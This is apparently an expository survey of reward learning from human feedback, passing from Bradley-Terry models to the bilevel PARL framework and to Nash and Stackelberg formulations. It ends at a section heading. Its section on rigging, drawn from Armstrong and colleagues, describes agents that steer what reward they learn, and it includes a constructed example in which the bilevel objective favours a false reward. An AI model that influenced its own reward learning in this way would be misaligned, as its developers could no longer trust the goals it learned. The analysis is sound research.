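# Learning rewards from human feedback when other agents respond and feedback may be strategic

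## How rewards are learned from preferences, and what the usual method assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores what the system did. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or doing a graceful backflip, nobody can write down a rule that computes this number, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. RLHF collects such comparisons, uses a statistical model to turn them into a reward, and trains the system to score highly on it.

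Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from nine hundred of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

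RLHF is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another source of reward, in which a language model grades an answer on each criterion in an explicit list, called a rubric.

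Standard RLHF treats a comparison as a measurement. It assumes that the comparison doesn't depend on the reward being learned, carries enough information, and is sincere. These assumptions can fail when other agents respond to the trained system, or when the people giving feedback have a stake in what the system learns.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF trains a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers usually start with a model that can already follow instructions and sample several responses from it for each prompt.

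Labelers then indicate which responses they prefer. A labeler is anyone whose comparisons or ratings become training data, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which are far from independent.

The next step fits a reward model, a function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). In practice this is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a score. Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The policy π generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts π to maximise

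average r(x, y) − τ × KL(π, π₀)

The second term penalizes the policy π for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before this step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect estimate, and without it the policy may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of improving. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With τ = 1, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 2.7 times what it was under π₀.

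After that the cycle can start again, with labelers judging the new policy's responses. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons are gathered at the beginning of training instead. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process, in which developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), by contrast, uses a publicly available reward model and collects no new labels, so any errors in that model can pass into the new policy.

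### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning "A is better than B" into numbers takes some theory of how people choose. Most preference tuning, according to Lambert, relies on the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted share of comparisons that favour A depends only on A's reward minus B's. The share is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

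Maximum likelihood fits the model by finding the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose labelers compared A and B 100 times and chose A 73 times. Let d be the unknown reward gap and s(d) the probability that the formula assigns to A. The log-probability of the data is 73 log s(d) + 27 log(1 − s(d)). It peaks where s(d) = 0.73, which gives d = log(73/27), or about 1.

Real datasets rarely repeat a pair a hundred times, so the reward model computes rewards from features of the text, which lets evidence about one pair carry over to similar pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still uses the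 Bradley-Terry formula and has the same limits.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between those rewards, so the predicted preferences stay the same. Comparisons among those responses therefore can't distinguish the old reward from the new one, however many are collected. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting their reward model's output so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

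The constant can also differ between situations. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) gives an example in which an owner keeps or replaces an engine, which has either low or high mileage. Rawat starts from one set of rewards, computes the best policy under a drift penalty, and then derives a reward from that policy.

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Reward recovered from the policy |
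|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

In both columns, keeping the engine at low mileage scores 1.5 higher than the alternative, which predicts that 82% of comparisons favour keeping it. At high mileage the difference is 0.7 in both columns, which predicts 67%. The columns differ when the two states are compared. Running the low-mileage engine is much better than running the worn one in the original, but slightly worse in the recovered version.

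This hardly matters for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because the policy does not choose its prompts and the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It matters when actions affect which situation comes next, because the agent then has to compare how good different states are.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if infinite, exhaustive data from it would be enough to infer a reward equivalent in behaviour to the true one. Whether a reward can be inferred this way depends heavily on which comparisons people make. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour determine the reward completely, except on transitions that can never happen. These fragments include an empty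 one with zero reward, and comparing a single step with it reveals the step's absolute reward. Labelers who only compare two responses to the same prompt never make that comparison.

Noise in labelers' choices makes it possible to estimate how much better one option is than another. If labelers always picked the better option, their choices would reveal only the order of the options. Because they sometimes err, a 95% split implies a larger gap than a 73% split. This inference is only as good as the assumption that people err in the way the formula describes.

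### When someone else's choice matters

The simplest case is a single policy facing fixed preferences. Optimisation and game theory provide the terms for describing what happens when other agents also act.

A bilevel problem is an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of a second optimisation. For example, a city that sets a road toll to reduce congestion must account for the routes drivers will take in response. It chooses the toll x to maximise F(x, y(x)), where y(x) solves the drivers' own problem given x. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds, as when a shop posts a price and a customer decides whether to buy. The follower is assumed to play a best response, which is the action that is best for it given what the others do. Paper, for instance, is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock.

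Many situations have no leader. A Markov game is a sequential decision problem in which several agents, each with its own reward, jointly determine what happens next, as when cars merge on a motorway. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, as when everyone drives on the right. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap. This is the sum of the most each agent could gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

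Coverage is how well a fixed dataset represents the behaviour that the learner must evaluate. In another of Rawat's engine examples, the dataset has forty transitions for each of three combinations of mileage and action, but none for replacing the engine at high mileage. Replacement is the right choice there, with a true value of 4.31. One standard algorithm estimated its value as 0, and another designed to be cautious estimated it as −2.78, so both would wrongly keep the engine.

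Games require broader data, because confirming an equilibrium requires knowing what each player would get by deviating from it. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that data on a single set of policies are not enough to learn an equilibrium, but that data on the equilibrium and every one-player deviation are. If a two-player game is drawn as a grid, with one player picking the row and the other the column, the data must cover the equilibrium's entire row and column, which *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes as a cross centred on the equilibrium.

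### Three assumptions

The usual way of fitting a reward assumes that the data do not depend on the reward being fitted. This is roughly true within one round of fitting. But the responses that people judge come from a policy trained on an earlier reward, and a different reward would have produced a different policy, with different responses and comparisons. Modeling this dependence gives a bilevel problem, with the reward on the upper level and the policy on the lower. The data can also depend on the reward through other agents, if an opponent adapts to the trained policy or a user's tastes shift with use.

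The method also assumes that the data determine the reward well enough for its intended use. Leaving a constant in the reward undetermined is harmless for a chatbot but may matter for an agent whose actions lead from one state to another. Rawat draws the conservative conclusion that RLHF can produce useful policies, but comparisons determine the reward only partly, and only in the cases the data cover.

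The usual method also assumes that labelers answer honestly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) observes that methods of eliciting preferences often assume people have consistent preferences and answer according to them, apart from some random noise. Honest labelers can still disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and much of the disagreement may have been sincere. But the basic formula uses one reward for everyone, and people who want different things from a shared system can gain by exaggerating.

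### Error, corruption and strategy

A labeler might rate a decent response 0 by mistake, as sabotage, or as a bargaining move. The number in the dataset is the same in each case, but what can be done about it depends on why the labeler chose it.

Treating errors as random means assuming that the labeler tries to answer truthfully and sometimes gets it wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some error, since it predicts that 27% of answers will favor the worse response when the reward gap is 1. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the gap by a reliability parameter β. At a gap of 1, the predicted share of answers favoring the better response rises from 73% to 88% with β = 2 and falls to 62% with β = 0.5. The comparisons depend only on the product of β and the gap, so a careless labeler with strong preferences looks the same as a careful one with weak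 preferences. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the gap. If the error model is right, the errors average out as labels accumulate.

A corruption model assumes nothing about the labeler and limits only how much of the data can be altered. In the definition that Nika and colleagues use, an attacker may inspect the whole dataset and change up to a share ε of the samples in any way, with ε below one half. The attacker is usually described as malicious, but the definition also covers changes caused by a software bug. For well-covered data, their guarantee bounds the Nash gap by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the dataset grows, while the second is nearly proportional to ε and does not shrink with more data.

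Strategic misreporting assumes a labeler who has a true preference, a stake in the outcome and some idea of how the system will use the answers. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 3, the average is 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what that person wants. Such misreports could make up a large share of the data, since every participant may have the same incentive. The incentive comes from the averaging, however, and a different rule can remove it. If the system used the median, the result would be 6 whether the third person reported 3 or 0. The median is strategyproof in this setting, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

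## RLHF as a two-level problem: the PARL framework

Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as fixed while it fits a reward, although a different reward would have led to different comparisons. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accounted for this dependence and were the first to write RLHF as a bilevel problem. They argue that the standard method fits the reward to an incorrect objective, which misaligns the resulting policies.

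### The two levels

Let ν stand for the parameters of the reward model and θ for those of the policy. The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning. For a given ν, it finds the policy with the highest expected total reward:

θ*(ν) = the θ that maximises V(ν, θ), the average of Σ γ^h r_ν(s_h, a_h)

Here s_h and a_h are the situation and the action at step h, and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The upper level chooses the reward:

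maximise over ν: G(ν) = the average of log P_ν(label), over pairs of trajectories generated by the policy θ*(ν)

A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. P_ν is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the two trajectories' total rewards. A comparison contributes −0.11 to the average if the reward model gave the labeler's choice a probability of 90%, and −2.30 if it gave 10%.

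This is the maximum likelihood fit of standard RLHF, except that standard RLHF takes its pairs from a fixed dataset. Here ν affects both the predicted labels and the policy that generates the trajectories. The labels follow a fixed human distribution that depends only on the pair shown. A new reward can therefore change which pairs people see but not how they judge a given pair, so the framework does not cover models that learn to influence their raters.

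The general framework allows other goals at the upper level. In one example, a government sets tax rates to maximise social welfare, while each household decides how much to work and spend. In another, a designer positions a workbench so that a robot arm uses little energy. The general objective can also include a regulariser Z(ν), which depends only on the reward parameters, but the RLHF version omits it.

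### The gradient that ordinary RLHF leaves incomplete

To improve the reward step by step, an algorithm needs the gradient of G with respect to ν. Since ν affects both the predictions and the pairs, the product rule gives a sum:

∇G = average of ∇ log P_ν(label) + average of [log P_ν(label) × ∇ log p_ν(pair)]

where p_ν(pair) is the chance that the policy θ*(ν) generates the pair. Call the left-hand part the fit term and the right-hand part the response term. Ordinary RLHF follows only the fit term, which improves predictions on the pairs at hand. The response term changes which pairs turn up. If raising a reward parameter makes well-predicted pairs more common, the response term pushes that parameter up, even when no single prediction gets better.

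The response term is hard to compute. The environment's dynamics don't depend on ν, so ∇ log p_ν(pair) reduces to a sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the steps of both trajectories. But the policy depends on ν only through θ*(ν), which is the output of a training run. Estimating the derivative of θ*(ν) by changing each reward parameter slightly in turn would require retraining the policy every time.

Implicit differentiation avoids the retraining. At the best policy, V has no slope left in θ:

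∂V/∂θ = 0 at θ = θ*(ν)

This holds for every ν, so the left-hand side stays at zero as ν changes. Differentiating it with respect to ν gives

∂²V/∂ν∂θ + (dθ*/dν) × ∂²V/∂θ² = 0

and therefore

dθ*/dν = −(∂²V/∂ν∂θ) / (∂²V/∂θ²)

In the toy case V = νθ − 2θ², the slope in θ is ν − 4θ, so the best θ is θ* = ν/4, and raising ν by 1 moves it by 1/4. The formula gives the same answer, −1/(−4), without first solving for θ*. The denominator measures how sharply V curves at its peak, so a change in the reward can move θ* much further when the peak is flat than when it is sharp.

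A real policy has many parameters, so the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of parameters. With a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries. The full gradient, which includes the policy's response, is called the hypergradient.

### A-PARL and what its convergence result covers

The algorithm, A-PARL, alternates between the levels. In each round, it takes K policy-gradient steps on the current reward to approximate the best policy. It then evaluates the second derivatives at that approximate policy, estimates the hypergradient from the policy's trajectories, and takes one step on the reward. After T rounds, it returns the last reward and the last policy.

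In the version published at ICLR, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) prove that the squared size of the hypergradient, averaged over the rounds, is at most a constant divided by the number of rounds T, so doubling T halves the bound. A hypergradient near zero means small changes to the reward no longer improve G, which is also true at a poor local optimum.

A-PARL uses the approximate policy both to compute derivatives and to generate the upper level's data, so the approximation causes errors in both. The proof shows that the resulting shift in the data is at most proportional to the trajectory's length times the distance between the approximate and the best policy parameters. In the proof, A-PARL shrinks this distance by taking t + 1 inner policy steps in round t, counting from zero, so a hundred rounds take 5,050 steps.

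The paper describes 1/T as a sample complexity, but T counts reward updates. The proof assumes exact oracles, meaning the algorithm can look up every gradient and second derivative without error. In practice, the algorithm would have to estimate them from trajectories and labels, and the theorem doesn't cover how many it would need.

The other demanding assumption is that, at the lower level, each reward has a single best policy and V satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the slope can be small only when the policy is close to optimal. The Hessian must also stay away from zero, since the formula divides by it. A very simple softmax policy fails these conditions, although Chakraborty and colleagues argue that common softmax policies meet them. Suppose there is one situation with two actions, A and B, and the policy picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If B has the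 higher reward, V keeps rising towards a limit as θ grows but never reaches a maximum. Its second derivative approaches zero as θ grows, and is exactly zero at θ = 0, where both actions are equally likely.

### Robotics experiments with simulated teachers

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on a simulated two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control Suite and a simulated robot arm from Meta-World that opens a door or presses a button. They compared it with PEBBLE, a leading method for learning from preferences, and with PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds unlabeled and augmented data. They scored each method by the true reward, which the algorithms had no direct access to, averaged over five random seeds.

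A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task, and it approached the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. On the door task, after 500,000 steps, the A-PARL robot could open the door while the PEBBLE robot got stuck.

These are good results for the algorithm as a whole, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. The experiments compare complete systems, so it is hard to tell how much the response term contributed. The implementation also used first-order approximations, so it departed from the algorithm in the theorem. Chakraborty and colleagues limited SURF's augmentations and pseudo-labels to keep the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that more or better ones could improve SURF significantly.

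Simulated teachers, which are programs with access to the true reward, compared all the robot trajectories in place of people, because human labels are hard to get in that quantity. The researchers made these teachers more lifelike by adding randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes. Experiments with them can show whether an algorithm recovers a known reward from imperfect answers. But the teachers have fixed preferences and no stake in the result. The experiments can't show what happens when people's tastes change as they use a system, when they can't tell which behaviour is better, or when they choose their answers to influence the resulting policy.

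### Easier ways to solve the same problem

Later work mostly kept the two-level objective and attacked the cost and the assumptions. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, let the reward and the policy vary together and charge a price whenever the policy falls short of the best one:

minimise: upper-level loss + λ × (best value possible under the reward − value of the current policy)

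If the reward gives action A 3 points and action B 1 point, a policy that picks B a quarter of the time earns 2.5 on average, a shortfall of 0.5 from the maximum of 3. The guarantee requires λ to grow like 1/δ to keep the shortfall near or below δ. A variant, the Bellman penalty, compares the policy's choices in each situation with the best available action values and only requires λ to grow like 1/√δ.

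Computing the gradient of the shortfall doesn't require a Hessian. Its gradient with respect to the reward parameters is the average gradient of the reward along the best policy's trajectories minus the average along the current policy's. The algorithm must still run the inner training to find a nearly optimal policy for every new reward. Shen and colleagues also add a regulariser on the policy, such as the KL penalty of standard RLHF, which guarantees that each reward has only one best policy.

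The two-level problem is also linked to direct preference optimization (DPO). When the policy makes a single choice and there is a KL penalty, the lower level has an exact solution, which is the reference probabilities reweighted by exp(r/τ). Substituting that solution into the upper level gives the DPO loss, except that the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. So for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, a formula gives the policy's response to a new reward, at least in the idealised case where the policy can represent any distribution.

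Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) obtain the hypergradient for longer tasks by a similar route in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*. They add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, to the lower-level reward. The best policy then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is an action's long-run value. These values solve an equation that, when applied to any two guesses, shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, which changes smoothly with the reward. This gives the derivative of the policy from first-order information alone, without assuming that the lower level is convex. The theory covers finite sets of situations and actions.

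In *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) proved the first bound on how much data these methods need when situations and actions are continuous, as they are for robots. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as 1/ε³, so halving the error ε takes about eight times the data. Their algorithm uses a penalty and no Hessian, but the proof still relies on a PL condition. Two papers from 2026, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* and *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the growth to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times the data.

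In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) drop the requirement of a unique best policy. They study lower-level problems with constraints, such as training a policy to be helpful while keeping a learned measure of harm within a limit. Several policies may be equally good, and the best one can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. They therefore define the upper-level objective using the policy that a specified training algorithm returns.

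To differentiate through such a training run, the method replaces each reward with a random value of fixed size, positive or negative, whose average is the original reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5% and −2 otherwise. The reward parameters then affect training only through these known probabilities, so the gradient can be computed from them without differentiating the policy updates. The drawback is a sample bound that grows as 1/ε⁸ when both levels must reach the same accuracy ε, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256.

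### Does the likelihood reward the right thing?

In RLHF, these methods still score a reward at the upper level by how well it predicts comparisons between behaviours of a policy trained on that reward. A reward can therefore score higher either by predicting the labels better or by producing behaviour whose labels are easier to predict.

The following example is made up and comes from none of the papers. An agent chooses between two actions. Action A leads to one of two equally good outcomes, each with a true reward of 9.2. Action B leads equally often to a mediocre outcome with a true reward of 4.6 or a terrible one with a true reward of 0. Labelers compare the outcomes of two runs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 4.6 means that they prefer the better outcome 99 times out of 100.

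With the true reward, the policy always chooses A. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so no reward model can achieve an average log-likelihood above log 0.5, or about −0.69.

A false reward might score the mediocre and terrible outcomes correctly but give both good outcomes −2.7. Action B averages 2.3 under this reward, so the policy always chooses B. In half of the pairs, both runs end the same way, so the labelers' choice is a coin flip and the objective averages −0.69. In the other half, a mediocre outcome is compared with a terrible one. The labelers choose 99 to 1, and the reward model predicts exactly that, so the objective averages −0.06. The overall average is about −0.37. PARL's objective therefore ranks the false reward above the true one and selects the worse action. The low score for A doesn't reduce the objective, because the policy never chooses A and the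 labelers never see its outcomes.

This pull comes from the response term, not the fit term. If the model can represent the true reward, the fit term is zero at the true reward whatever pairs the policy generates, because no change to the model would improve its predictions on average. The response term usually isn't zero there. Ordinary RLHF can still get stuck on B if its early policy never tries A, but its objective doesn't favor moving from A to B.

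The RLHF objective omits the framework's regulariser Z, and adding one of the usual kind would not prevent this. Suppose Z subtracts c times the sum of the squared rewards. A reward function that leads to A then scores at most about −0.69, by keeping every reward close to zero. A reward function that leads to B can separate the mediocre outcome from the terrible one by a small gap g, with A rated just below B's average. This improves the likelihood by roughly g/4, while the penalty grows with g², so for any c, a small enough gap gives a higher score. The penalty makes the rewards smaller, but the agent still chooses B.

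A regulariser that penalised low scores for A's outcomes would work if its penalty were larger than the 0.32 that the false reward gains in likelihood. But its designer would already need to know that those outcomes are good.

Standard RLHF penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference policy, and PARL's formulation does not. Such a penalty can do more, because it keeps A in the data. Suppose the reference policy picks each action half the time, and let τ be the weight of the KL penalty.

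| Weight τ | Score of the true reward | Score of the false reward | Share of B under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.37 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.1% |
| 10 | −0.36 | −2.59 | 33% |

At τ = 1 the false reward still has a higher likelihood than the true reward. At τ = 10 its likelihood is much lower than the true reward's, because its policy now picks A 38% of the time and labelers keep preferring outcomes that the reward model ranks last. But a penalty this strong also makes the policy trained on the true reward choose the worse action a third of the time. Even at τ = 10, the true reward isn't optimal for the upper level. Lowering the score of A's outcomes from 9.2 to 7.3 raises the likelihood to −0.34, because the policy picks B slightly more often and fewer comparisons have even odds.

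Nothing like this showed up in the robotics experiments, where A-PARL came close to the policy trained on the true reward. One possible reason is that changing a neural network's reward for one movement also changes its rewards for others, so it can't freely lower the reward for behaviour that the policy has stopped producing. The example shows that the objective permits this outcome, but it doesn't show how often training would lead to it.

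The problem comes more from the choice of upper-level goal than from having two levels. In the tax and workbench examples, the upper level measures something the designer wants. Holding the data fixed would also close the loophole. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also learns a reward at the upper level and trains a model on it at the lower level, but it measures likelihood on a fixed dataset, so no reward can improve its score by changing the data used to evaluate it.

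### Rigging what a system learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) had examined a similar loop from the agent's side. An agent that learns its reward while maximising it can score highly by influencing what it learns.

The main example from Armstrong and colleagues is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier to do well in and gives a reward of 10, against 1 for medicine. If the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor, it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the reward the agent can expect to learn depends on its actions. In an unriggable process, that expectation is the same for every policy.

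An agent in a riggable process may accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother also lowers the child's score by one point. Judged as a banker, the child would get 9 points by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father. Judged as a doctor, it would get 0 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father. Asking the father is better by either standard, yet the child asks the mother because it then gets 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

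An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black are equally likely to be the favoured side either way, so the expected reward function doesn't change. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

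Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. The child's question meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals what both think. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

In the coin-flip example, the policy just maximises the reward it is given, so it doesn't rig anything. The upper-level optimisation does the steering, by picking a reward partly for the data it will produce. But the learned reward again depends on behaviour as well as on what people want. Under an uninfluenceable process, seeing only B's outcomes would not change the estimate for A.

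Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent maximises the reward it would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy. The closest equivalent in RLHF is to collect all comparisons from a policy that doesn't change with the reward. That removes any gain from steering the data, but it brings back the problem that Christiano and colleagues met in Pong, where a reward model was trained only on early clips, which didn't cover most of what the later policy would do.

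## Rewards defined by an opponent: Nash and Stackelberg learning from human feedback

PARL and the bilevel methods that followed it change how developers fit a reward, but they still score each behaviour on its own. Game-based methods instead value a response by the chance that a labeler prefers it to an opposing policy's response, and they optimise that policy too. How well a response does can therefore depend on the opponent.

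### A cycle that no reward can represent

Suppose fifteen labelers rank three responses to a prompt.

| Ranking, best first | Labelers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

Nine of the fifteen labelers prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C, and nine prefer C to A. Each response therefore beats the next with probability 0.6, although every labeler has a consistent ranking. Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785.

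No reward can predict all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. If labelers compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of the time against B and 40% against C, which averages to 50%, and B and C also average 50%. The best fit therefore gives all three the same reward, and a policy trained on that reward with a KL penalty stays at its reference policy.

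The fitted rewards change with the mixture of comparisons. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the fitted gaps are 0.41 each, and the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Munos and colleagues show more generally that the fitted reward depends on which policy produced the responses whenever the Bradley-Terry formula can't represent the preferences exactly.

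Repeated rounds of RLHF can then cycle. If the current policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the best-fitting reward ranks C highest, because C beats A, the most common response. Data dominated by C would then favor B, and data dominated by B would favor A again.

A preference model avoids this by taking both responses as input and estimating the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other. It can output 0.6 for each pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would learn the same probabilities whichever policy generated the pairs.

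### The Nash solution

Once there is no score to maximise, training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

P(π over π′) is the average chance that a labeler prefers a response from π to one from π′. In the example, a policy that always answers A guarantees only 0.4, since the opponent can always answer C. A policy that picks each response a third of the time scores 0.5 against A, the average of 0.5 when it answers A, 0.4 when it answers B and 0.6 when it answers C. It also scores 0.5 against B and C. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent could copy it and win half the time. When both players use this mixture, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

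*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering the problem in this form. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, which guarantees a single equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a solution from economics in which players are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

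Training against the latest version of the policy can cycle around the equilibrium without converging. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, instead uses an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference policy. At each step, it starts from the blend and multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the blend), where η is the step size. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most proportional to 1/T. Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing many copies of a large language model. The convergence proof for Nash-MD covers policies small enough to write as a table of probabilities.

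The choice of opponent made a large difference when the researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. A model whose opponent put a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. A model trained purely against itself won 48.9% of the time, and one trained only against the fixed reference policy won 14.8%. The researchers caution that this isn't a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because the two used different learned models and they didn't tune the settings closely.

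Even when the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, winning more often is a different goal from earning more reward. In an example from the same paper, three responses have rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that picks the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best response one-third of the time earns an average reward of 0.73. Always picking the middle response earns less, 0.69, but beats the mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. If the policy is free to choose any response, always picking the best one is optimal for both goals. The optimal policies can differ when a constraint or a KL penalty prevents this.

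### A leader whose response is visible

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let the players move in turn. The leader π answers the prompt with y. The follower ω sees the prompt and that answer, and replies with y′. Training solves

maximise over π, minimise over ω: average of P(y over y′) − τ_L × KL(π, π₀) + τ_F × KL(ω, ω₀)

where π₀ and ω₀ are the reference policies. The follower is a second policy that the developer trains, so it has no private preferences to hide.

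Without the penalties, the leader in the example gets 0.4 whatever it does, because the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Mixing doesn't help, because the follower sees the response that the leader actually drew. If the follower knew only the leader's probabilities, as in a standard Stackelberg game, an equal mixture would still earn 0.5. The lower value doesn't make the leader a worse policy than the Nash mixture, since the leader faces a better-informed opponent.

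The leader therefore has no reason to randomise, and there is always a solution in which both players act deterministically. If the cycle is uneven, the leader picks the response that loses by the smallest margin to its strongest rival. Pásztor and colleagues consider deterministic behaviour useful where people need consistent answers.

With the penalties, the follower's best policy has the same form as in standard RLHF, with P(y′ over y) as the reward and τ_F as the penalty weight. If the reference policy is uniform and τ_F is 0.1, the follower responds to A with C 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%, and the leader's win rate rises to 0.44.

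A trained follower can also revise answers after deployment. Suppose a user's favourite is A and the system's first answer is random. Two independent draws from the Nash mixture include A 56% of the time, and three draws 70%. If the follower chooses each later answer, the system moves around the cycle and shows A within two answers 67% of the time, and always within three. With only three possible answers, a system that never repeated itself would do equally well. The follower would need to do better than that when there are too many answers to try them all.

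### Experiments from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters

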